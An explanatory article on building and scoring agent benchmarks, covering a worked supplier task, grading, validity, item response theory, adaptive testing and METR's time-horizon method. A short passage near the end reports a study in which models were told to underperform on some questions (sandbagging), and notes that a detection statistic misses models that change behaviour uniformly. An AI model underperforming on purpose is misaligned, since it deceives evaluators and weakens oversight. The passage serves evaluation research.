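# Difficulty-aware benchmarks for AI agents: measuring search, decision-making and content creation task by task

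## How an agent benchmark works, and where difficulty comes in

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with fixed rules for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress. Older benchmarks for language models consist mostly of questions with one short answer each. An agent benchmark consists of jobs that take many steps, such as repairing a program or booking a trip under an airline's rules. The main score is usually the percentage of jobs a system finishes. A difficulty-aware benchmark also records how hard each job is and has separate scores for search, decision-making and content creation, so readers can tell which kinds of work a system can handle and up to what difficulty.

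### The agent and its scaffold

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code, to complete a task. Specialists do not agree on a much stricter definition. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the summary of an expert workshop at the Brookings Institution, describes some definitions that centre on tool use, others that centre on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others that require continual learning. Tabassi and colleagues prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree and ask what functions a system can perform, which is also the practical question for anyone building a test.

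A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it (prompts, tools, memory, retry rules) that turns the text into action. When the model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to what the model reads next. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and the scaffold together. The same model may get a different score in a different scaffold, so a results table that lists only model names omits part of what produced the scores.

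### A task: choosing a supplier

A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Suppose a company needs 200 office chairs. The agent gets a browser and a shared folder of documents, and is told to research five suppliers, choose one that fits the budget and purchasing policy, and write a two-page recommendation for the purchasing manager. The budget is $40,000 including freight. The policy requires delivery within 30 days and a current certificate for ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. The company wants the cheapest supplier that meets these conditions.

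The author of the task has planted these facts in the folder and on the suppliers' pages:

| Supplier | Price per chair | Freight | Total for 200 | Delivery | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150 | $2,000 | $32,000 | 21 days | No |
| B | $165 | $1,800 | $34,800 | 45 days | Yes |
| C | $172 | $2,600 | $37,000 | 28 days | Yes |
| D | $181 | $1,000 | $37,200 | 14 days | Yes |
| E | $205 | none | $41,000 | 10 days | Yes |

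Only C and D meet every condition, and C is $200 cheaper. As a trap, the folder also contains an expired quote from D at $175 per chair, which would lower D's total to $36,000.

The chair example is invented, but researchers build similar tasks. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives an agent a list of five vendors with prices, quality and delivery times, and a purchasing rule about the same ISO certificate. Anyone can verify whether a supplier holds the certificate, so the score is not open to dispute.

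### One run, from task to score

Before a run, software sets up a clean copy of the environment: the folder, the web pages and the tools, with nothing left over from earlier attempts. Then the loop starts. *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general agents from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, contains a formal account of it. At each step t the environment has a state, which here means everything in the folder, on the web pages and in the files that the agent has written so far. The agent never sees the whole state. It receives an observation oₜ, for example the text of one quote, and picks its next action aₜ on the basis of the history up to that point:

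hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The action may be a message, a tool call or a final submission. It changes the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent submits, runs out of steps or tool calls, or hits an environment failure.

Even a simple supplier task is awkward because the agent observes only part of the state. If it opens D's expired quote and looks no further, it receives no error message, and everything it has seen is consistent.

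After the run, the grader decides whether, or how well, the agent did the task. In the notation of *OmniaBench*, the grader takes the full record of the run and returns a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and scores on a rubric, a list of separate criteria. A grader can be a program, a person or a second language model (an LLM judge). Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "37 thousand dollars" where the program expects "$37,000". LLM judges can grade free text, but their verdicts can change when they grade the same answer again, and someone has to calibrate them against human graders. Human experts set the standard for the other two and cost the most.

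Anthropic separates the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent ends its run by announcing that it has saved the recommendation memo, the announcement is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the folder now contains a two-page file. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the exact path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not foresee. But the memo alone may not show what the agent found along the way, which makes it hard to score each stage separately. One solution is to require the agent to save its table of supplier facts next to the memo, though this changes the task slightly by nudging the agent towards orderly work.

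With both files in hand, a grader can check each stage:

- **Search.** The saved table should hold 20 facts (price, freight, delivery time and certificate for five suppliers). A program compares them with the true values, and can also check that each fact points to a current document.
- **Decision-making.** One check is whether the chosen supplier obeys the budget and the policy. Another is whether it is the best such supplier. Choosing A breaks the policy, while choosing D breaks no rule and wastes $200.
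- **Content creation.** A program can count the pages and compare the memo's figures with the table. Whether the reasons are clear to a manager who has never opened the folder is a judgement for a person or an LLM judge with a rubric.

More realistic versions give the grader more to check. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a purchasing example in which the instruction omits a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The limit may appear in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. A grader could then check whether the agent noticed the gap, looked in the right records and, if the limit wasn't there, asked the manager.

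### Success rate, partial credit and repeated attempts

The success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that the grader passes. Usually a task passes only if the work meets every requirement, so an agent that almost finishes a task scores the same as one that never starts it.

Partial credit is the share of a task's checkpoints that an agent meets, even if it fails the task as a whole. Suppose the supplier task has ten checkpoints: five for correct records (one per supplier), one for obeying the budget and policy, one for choosing the cheapest admissible supplier, and three for the memo's length, clarity and consistency with the agent's own table. An agent that relies on the expired quote gets four records right and writes a good memo, but it picks D, which obeys the budget and policy but isn't the cheapest admissible supplier. It earns 4 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 8 out of 10 and still fails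 the task. This score depends heavily on how the task's author divides the work into checkpoints. If all the records together counted as one checkpoint and the other five stayed the same, the same work would earn 4 out of 6. Subtotals for each stage depend less on such choices than the total does.

Language models also vary from run to run, so careful evaluators give an agent several attempts at each task. If it passes a fraction p of its attempts, two quantities describe what happens over k tries:

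- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success;
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that every attempt succeeds.

With p = 75% and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. The company would look at pass@3 if a manager reads three drafts and keeps the best, and at pass^3 if the agent orders chairs with nobody watching. Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. This is one reason for the clean environment, since notes left over from an earlier attempt would change the test.

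### Three capabilities, usually mixed

It helps to define the three capabilities by what a grader compares, so that the grader can apply the definitions. Search is finding facts that the task description leaves out but the agent can reach. The grader compares the findings with facts known in advance. Decision-making is choosing between options, given the facts, under stated goals and limits. The grader compares the choice with the best or the permitted ones. Content creation is producing a document or other piece of work for a reader. It rarely has a single right answer, so the grader needs a rubric.

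Other builders divide abilities differently. *AgentOmnia* (2026), Huawei Cloud's system for generating agent tasks and training agents on them, sorts the abilities that tasks require into ten groups. Three are close to the ones above: information gathering, planning and decision-making, and office and document handling. But its document group includes reading and extracting as well as writing, while in the supplier task reading a quote is plainly part of search. Because there is no single natural way to draw these boundaries, a benchmark has to publish its definitions next to its scores.

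Most real tasks mix capabilities. The team's example is a procurement request, which may need task understanding, information gathering, planning, tool use and state management (keeping track of progress). They therefore let one task carry several labels. This describes the tasks accurately, but if a capability's score is the success rate on all tasks with its label, one failed supplier task lowers the scores for search, decision-making and content creation alike, whichever stage went wrong.

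Checks at each stage fix only part of this problem. The agent that read the expired quote and chose D had listed D at $36,000 and C at $37,000, so D was the right choice on its own figures. A grader that accepts only C would record a failure of decision-making, while one that uses the agent's own table would record a sound decision after a failed search. I would not call either grader wrong, because the first measures whether the agent chose the correct option and the second measures whether its choice followed from the information it had.

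Splitting the task gives a cleaner separation. One version gives the agent the correct table and asks only for a choice, and another supplies both the table and the choice and asks only for the memo. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in general terms that evaluators identify the sub-components of what they measure and either measure them separately or keep them from confounding the result. The guidance formally excludes agent tests from its scope but notes that much of it applies to them. Splitting also has a drawback. Part of the difficulty of a whole job is discovering halfway through the memo that a figure is missing and going back to look for it, and the split versions remove that difficulty. A benchmark meant to provide both kinds of information needs some split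 tasks and some whole ones.

### Where difficulty comes in

A benchmark can only distinguish between agents if its tasks are at the right difficulty. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the coverage and difficulty of agent benchmarks, explains that when every task is too easy, a benchmark soon stops distinguishing between the best agents (saturation), and when every task is too hard, it can't rank agents either.

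Difficulty is separate from capability, because the same capability can face an easy or a hard test. *AgentOmnia* treats document handling as a capability, and evidence scattered over many long files as a condition under which an agent has to use it. It lists eight such conditions, including vague goals, conflicting sources and long chains of dependent steps, and marks which ones each task contains. In the supplier task, a task writer can make the search harder by burying the quotes among forty irrelevant files, and the decision harder by adding volume discounts and a second order due in March. The memo becomes harder if it has a second reader, such as a finance director who cares about different things from the purchasing manager.

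Designers who change a task to make it harder are still guessing what agents find hard. Forty extra files in a folder may not make a task harder for an agent that can search by keyword. Difficulty can also be measured by the time a person needs or by an expert's label, or estimated from agents' results with a statistical model. These measures may rank the same tasks differently.

Without such a scale, an average score can hide important differences between agents. Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, and two agents each score 50%. One may have solved all the easy tasks and no hard ones, and the other five of each. Or one agent may fail its ten tasks at the search stage, while the other finds every fact but writes unusable memos. A buyer should respond differently to these two failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent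 Reliability* that accuracy alone also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that the agent passes on a task. An agent that always passes ten tasks and always fails the other ten scores 1, while an agent that passes half its attempts on every task scores 0. The chance of passing all three of three attempts at a task (pass^3), averaged over the tasks, is 50% for the consistent agent and 12.5% for the erratic one.

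### Four kinds of validity

Separate scores and a difficulty scale are useful only if each score measures the ability it is named after. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for this. An agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it succeeded.

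**Task validity** means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The supplier task is invalid if supplier C is always first in the folder, because an agent that picks the first name would pass. It is also invalid if C's certificate is on a page that fails to load, because a capable agent could not succeed.

**Outcome validity** means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. A program that only looks for the words "Supplier C" in the memo would pass a memo that advises against Supplier C. Auditors have found faults in both links in widely used benchmarks.

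**Construct validity** is how well a score measures the ability it is named after. If agents fail the choice between C and D almost entirely because of the expired quote, the "decision-making" score mostly measures search.

**Predictive validity** is how well a score forecasts performance on new tasks or in real use. In the chair example, the score has predictive validity if agents with higher scores also give a real purchasing department better recommendations.

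A benchmark also needs to cover the ability it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a further kind of validity, content validity, and gives the example of a tool-use benchmark that samples only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically. A supplier benchmark would have the same defect if it graded the choice of supplier, ignored the memo and reported "procurement ability".

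In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues draw on psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, to argue that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can observe directly, from a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems gives reasonable support to the claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same success gives far weaker support to the claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, since human reasoning also draws on common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

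Salaudeen and colleagues judge a claim by asking whether it is about a criterion or a construct, whether the test measured that same property, and whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. Claims that are further from what was measured need more evidence.

Suppose an agent chooses the right supplier in 15 of 20 supplier tasks. The claim that it chose correctly in 75% of these tasks is about a criterion, and requires little more than a sound grader. The claim that it is good at decision-making is about a construct, and requires tests of other kinds of decisions and evidence that failed searches are not driving the result. The claim that it will choose well for our purchasing department extends to new cases, perhaps by way of the same construct, and requires results from real purchases. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a test too weak to support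 a broad claim can still support a narrower one. Difficulty is one of the things that narrows the claim. If all 20 tasks had five suppliers and a tidy folder, the 75% is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a purchase with fifty suppliers and three conflicting price lists.

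## Statistical models: estimating difficulty from pass and fail records

An agent that picks the right supplier in 15 of 20 tasks scores 75%. That score depends on both the agent's ability and the tasks' difficulty, which can't be separated using the score alone. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate both from records of which agents passed which tasks. It comes from psychometrics, and testing bodies have used it for exams such as the SAT, the American college admission test.

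### The Rasch model

The simplest model in the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each agent one number and each task one number, and predicts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the probability that the agent passes the task in one attempt. The agent's ability and the task's difficulty are on the same scale. The function exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The probability depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so statisticians measure it in "logits". A gap of 2.2 logits means odds of about nine to one.

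Suppose an agent has ability 0. The formula gives it a 90% chance of passing a task of difficulty −2.2 and a 10% chance of passing one of difficulty +2.2. If a benchmark has equal numbers of each, the agent's expected score is 50%. If the builder changes the mix to 80% easy tasks and 20% hard ones, the expected score rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, even though the agent's ability is still 0.

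### Fitting the model to a table

The data form a table with one row per agent and one column per task. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, or a count of passes if the agent made several attempts. Some cells may be empty. To fit the model, software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded table most probable. It starts with guessed values and computes P(success) for every cell. Then it raises the ability of agents that passed more tasks than predicted, raises the difficulty of tasks that fewer agents passed than predicted, and repeats until the values settle. At the best fit, each agent's predicted number of passes equals its actual number.

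For example, if an agent passes two of three tasks with difficulties −2.2, 0 and +2.2, its estimated ability is about 1.2, because at that ability its predicted chances of passing are 97%, 77% and 27%, which add up to about two passes.

The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero point, often by setting the average ability to 0. An ability of 1.2 in one fit can't be compared directly with 1.2 in another, since the second group of agents may be stronger. No finite difficulty best fits a task that every agent passes or every agent fails, so analysts usually add an assumption (a "prior") that extreme values are unlikely, which pulls the estimates towards the middle.

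### What one attempt is worth

An attempt at a task gives more information about an agent's ability when the result is harder to predict. If the agent has probability p of passing, the attempt gives p(1 − p) units of Fisher information. This is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when the agent has a 50% chance of passing, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when the chance is 90% or 10%. A well-matched task therefore gives nearly three times as much information as one the agent passes, or fails, 90% of the time.

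The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information over all tasks. A hundred well-matched tasks give 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.20 logits. A hundred tasks that the agent passes 90% of the time give 9 units and a standard error of 0.33, and it would take about 278 of them to match the first set. When agents improve and start passing 99% of the tasks, the benchmark is saturated and each attempt adds only about 0.01 units.

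### When every agent takes every task

In the three-task example, the fit used only the number of passes, so an agent that passed the two hardest tasks and failed the easiest would also get an ability of 1.2. If every agent takes every task, the predicted number of passes rises with ability in the same way for all of them, so Rasch abilities rank agents exactly as raw success rates do.

When agents attempt different tasks, the one with the lower pass rate can have the higher estimated ability. Suppose one agent passes 90% of a set with difficulty −2.2 and another passes 30% of a set with difficulty +2.2. The first has ability 0 and the second about 1.35. This comparison requires a link between the two sets, such as other agents that tried both. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell whether the second set was harder or the second agent weaker.

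*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to a complete table, in which eleven agents each made four attempts at all 250 tasks. In each task, an agent must find and repair security flaws planted in real open-source software without being told what or where they are. The benchmark was first published in October 2026, and in the version of 10 November, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 67.1% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 64.2%, behind Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon. The table does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The fitted abilities are in the same order as the success rates, and the intervals around the top four overlap.

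The fitted model also estimates the difficulty of each task. Sixty-six of the 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should pass them less than half the time. When the team refitted the model to resampled data, this count mostly fell between 48 and 78. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The benchmark therefore still has room to separate stronger agents. A success rate of 67% does not establish this by itself, because an agent could reach it by always passing two thirds of the tasks and always failing the rest.

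The map is imprecise, though, because each task's difficulty is estimated from 44 attempts. These supply at most 44 × 0.25 = 11 units of information, so the standard error is at least 0.30 logits. Four attempts by the same agent also provide less information than one attempt each by four different agents.

Models that give each agent a single ability also miss differences in which tasks agents can do. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 always failed. Some of this is luck, but the leading agent also changes from one class of security flaw to another. Models with several abilities per agent, such as BenchMIRT, allow for these differences.

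### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a second number, its discrimination a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

If two tasks have difficulty 0 but one has discrimination a = 2 and the other a = 0.5, an agent of ability 1 passes the first 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time. An agent of ability −1 passes them 12% and 38% of the time. The second task separates the two agents less well, perhaps because its result depends on a web page that loads only sometimes. The information in an attempt becomes a² × p(1 − p), so when the agent has an even chance of passing either task, an attempt at the first gives sixteen times as much information as an attempt at the second. The fit now weights each pass by the task's discrimination,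 so the ranking can differ from the ranking by success rate even when every agent takes every task.

In practice, a more complex scoring method often gives nearly the same results as a simpler one. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted the Rasch and two-parameter models to 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The two-parameter model fitted the data better, but its ability estimates correlated 0.995 with the Rasch estimates. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that ability estimates gave nearly the same order as raw scores on six safety benchmarks (rank correlations from 0.97 to 1.00).

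They also point out that the ability scale spreads out models whose scores crowd together near the top. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, while their abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the scale is logarithmic. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look almost alike, but a model with the first score fails 43 times as many questions (4.3% compared with 0.1%).

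Other data do need the second parameter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, August 2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight.

But discrimination is hard to estimate from few test takers. The team split its 192 models into two halves, estimated discrimination separately on each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating questions in the first half still discriminated well in the second. On one benchmark, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors raised this to 68%. A builder with eleven agents, as in CWE-bench, has much less data, so the Rasch model is the safer choice.

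Some researchers add two further parameters. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a four-parameter model for coding agents, with a floor for lucky guesses and a "feasibility ceiling", the highest success rate a perfect agent could reach. The ceiling is attractive for agent benchmarks because it can distinguish a faulty task from an extremely difficult one. For example, if a grader wrongly rejects seven in ten correct solutions, the ceiling is 30%. Estimating the ceiling requires many attempts by agents strong enough to reach it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, on their safety questions, the extra parameters rarely improved the fit enough to justify them.

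### Predicting difficulty without running every agent

All of these methods need agents to attempt the tasks first. In *Agent Psychometrics* (April 2026), Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues put the average cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. They tried to predict results on four coding benchmarks for agents and tasks that have no records yet. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, agents repair existing software. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they do jobs in a computer terminal, and in GSO, they must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's improved version.

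Ge and colleagues changed the Rasch model in two ways. First, they replaced the agent's single ability with the sum of the language model's ability and the scaffold's ability. This makes it possible to predict how a known model would do in a known scaffold when nobody has run the two together. It also links separate leaderboards, which share models and scaffolds more often than they share complete agents.

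They predicted each task's difficulty from its content. Claude Opus 4.6 read the problem, the tests and the reference solution, then rated the task on 12 features, such as the specialist knowledge required and how hard a solution is to check. GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated three more, including the size of the codebase. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from the ratings. They also tried embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

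They measured success by AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pass received a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen fail, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. There were four tests, each with different records hidden during fitting:

| Hidden records | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction | Rasch model fitted to all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
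| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Random passes and fails | SWE-bench Verified | – | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | – | 0.870 | 0.919 |
| | GSO | – | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 0.925 | 0.935 |
| New pairs of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
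| A whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

For new tasks and new benchmarks, the table shows predictions based on the ratings alone. Adding embeddings changed the results by about 0.02 at most. The baseline is the agent's average success rate for new tasks, the task's average success rate for new pairs, and the language model's success rate, regardless of scaffold, for a new benchmark. The last column is a practical upper limit because the model used there also had access to the hidden records.

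Predictions for new pairs closed at least 80% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. New tasks were harder to predict. The ratings closed about half of the gap on SWE-bench Verified and about a third elsewhere, and Ge and colleagues call their predictions for whole new benchmarks a coarse first estimate. The results also depended on what the rater could read, since an agent task's difficulty can lie in the surrounding files. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 with the problem statement alone and 0.845 with the code, tests and solution as well.

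In the test on random passes and fails, the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's ability did almost as well as a Rasch model with a separate ability for each agent (the differences were 0.005 or less). This is weak evidence that the two abilities are additive, because when Ge and colleagues used the larger of the two instead of the sum, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937.

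Bulut tested this by adding a term for each pair of model and scaffold. The term was statistically necessary but small on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the SWE-bench runs where several models shared several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. On the full leaderboard the scaffold seemed to account for 38%, but 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the effects of model and scaffold.

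On SWE-bench Verified, predictions for unseen pairs of model and scaffold missed the actual success rate by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points for the plain average of the same model's other runs. So a builder who wants to know what a scaffold contributes has to run the same few models in each scaffold.

### What estimated difficulty absorbs

In August 2026, Krsteski and Meyer extended the work beyond coding in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task. They collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work. They fitted a Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty, then tried to predict that difficulty from the task description.

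Krsteski and Meyer began by showing that AUC is a poor measure of difficulty predictions, because it also rewards knowing which agents are strong. If one agent passes 90% of its tasks and another passes 10%, a predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still gets an AUC of 0.90, because a random pass probably comes from the strong agent and a random fail from the weak one. In their data, a constant difficulty scored 0.715, and giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806. The baselines in Ge and colleagues' study reflect the same effect, so the improvement over the baseline is more informative than the AUC itself.

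Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well the predictions ordered the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty, using rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The length of the task description gave a correlation of 0.086. For a more elaborate predictor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about the task, and the researchers measured how uncertain a small open model's predictions were for each next word of that text. This gave 0.193. All the features together, including embeddings and the uncertainty of five small models, gave 0.399. On a benchmark not used to train the predictor, the correlation fell to 0.225.

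In a related test, the full predictor picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, where chance is 50%. The researchers estimate that predicting difficulty takes about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to measure it with ten runs per task. The predictor is accurate enough to sort draft tasks before testing them, but not to assign a final difficulty.

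A more basic problem is that anything that makes agents fail raises the Rasch difficulty, because the model uses only passes and fails. Krsteski and Meyer list feasibility, the strictness of the grader, familiarity and noise as factors that can affect the estimate. In the supplier task, if the page with supplier C's certificate never loads, almost every agent fails and the estimated difficulty is very high. If the task was copied from a website in the language models' training data, the estimate is low. Neither estimate is a good measure of how hard it is to choose a supplier.

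One proposed way to find flawed tasks is to compare the difficulty predicted from a task's description with the difficulty estimated from pass and fail records. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is much easier may be one that agents have seen before. The comparison was tried on two SWE-bench Verified tasks that an OpenAI audit had already discussed. One, whose instructions lacked necessary information, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other, an example of contamination, was 0.56 standard deviations easier. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but two cases are weak evidence. Predicted and estimated difficulty have a correlation of only about 0.4, so the typical prediction error is around 0.9 standard deviations and a gap of 0.56 is ordinary. The method can help people decide which tasks to inspect first, but they still have to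 inspect them.

The same comparison can reveal unusual agents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to act with extra caution on some of the questions in a test, a simple form of sandbagging (hiding one's normal behaviour from evaluators). A statistic measuring how improbable a model's passes and fails are, given its estimated ability, flagged 90% or more of these runs, while also flagging 10% of normal models. It flagged only 35% when the models changed their behaviour on every question, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability.

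### Adaptive testing

Once a benchmark has difficulty estimates, an evaluator can test a new agent on a fraction of the tasks. Computerized adaptive testing starts with a rough estimate of the agent's ability, gives the agent the most informative task at that ability, updates the estimate after the result, and chooses the next task the same way. Under the Rasch model, the most informative task is always the remaining one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The test stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

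An adaptive test keeps choosing tasks near the agent's level, so both strong and weak agents pass about half of them. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw pass rate on the selected tasks as the score on the full benchmark. The evaluator has to use the fitted model to calculate what the agent would score on all the tasks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on their eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total. They estimated the question parameters from three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. Using so few questions cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%.

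The advantage of adaptive selection shrank as the test grew. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection kept its lead for longer on a combined score over all eight, where random selection needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptively chosen ones.

This study tested language models on single safety questions, not agents on long tasks. An agent's attempt can take an hour and cost several dollars, so saving attempts matters more for agents, but choosing tasks one at a time prevents the evaluator from running them in parallel. Difficulty estimates for agent tasks are also usually based on fewer test takers.

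Some evidence comes from coding agents. Ge and colleagues tested 30 new pairs of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the ability predicted by adding the model's and scaffold's separate effects. Before the first task, this estimate was already as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks, but by roughly 40 tasks the methods were about equally accurate. In Bulut's test on the same benchmark, 25 adaptively chosen tasks predicted the success rate on all 500 to within 3.2 points on average. With 25 random tasks, the error was 7.0 points for the raw pass rate and 4.8 after he corrected it using the fitted task difficulties. More than half of the improvement therefore came from knowing how hard the tasks were, which doesn't require adaptive selection.

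A short test can at best reproduce the result of the full benchmark, including its faults. If a broken supplier task has a high estimated difficulty, an adaptive test will tend to give it to the strongest agents, because it appears to match their ability.

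## Human yardsticks: expert labels and completion times

Estimating a task's difficulty from agents' results takes many runs, and broken web pages and over-strict graders can make a task look harder than it is. Benchmark designers can instead judge difficulty in human terms, by sorting tasks into levels, timing experts on them, or rating the mental abilities each task needs.

### Level labels

GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, sorts its questions into three levels. The question writers recorded how many steps and tools they needed to answer each one. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions usually need five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions have no upper limit on steps or tools.

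In the first tests, in November 2023, agents did worse at each higher level. GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand correctly answered about 30% of Level 1 questions, 10% of Level 2 and none of Level 3. Current agents are far stronger, so these figures are only evidence that the levels are in the right order of difficulty. People's scores fell much less, from 94% to 92% to 87%, so the levels mainly describe how much work a question takes and barely predict whether a person will get it right.

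Labels like these are easy to produce, but the number of steps depends on the route to the answer. A question that took its author eight steps may take an agent two if a single web page states the answer. The labels also only rank the levels, so they don't show whether Level 3 is slightly or vastly harder than Level 2.

Labels in units of time are more informative. In SWE-bench Verified, annotators placed each bug report in one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. These labels are still guesses and can be biased. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) suspect that the annotators underestimated how long contractors need for the easier bugs. Their team at METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, timed people directly instead.

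### How the time horizon works

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts only. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours.

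The 170 tasks in the March 2025 paper take people from one second to about 30 hours. Picking the shell script from a list of four files takes three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each in METR's current procedure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

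P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. This is the Rasch formula with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty and a separate slope for each agent. To find the human time at which the agent succeeds with some other probability p, METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions rearranges the formula:

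horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

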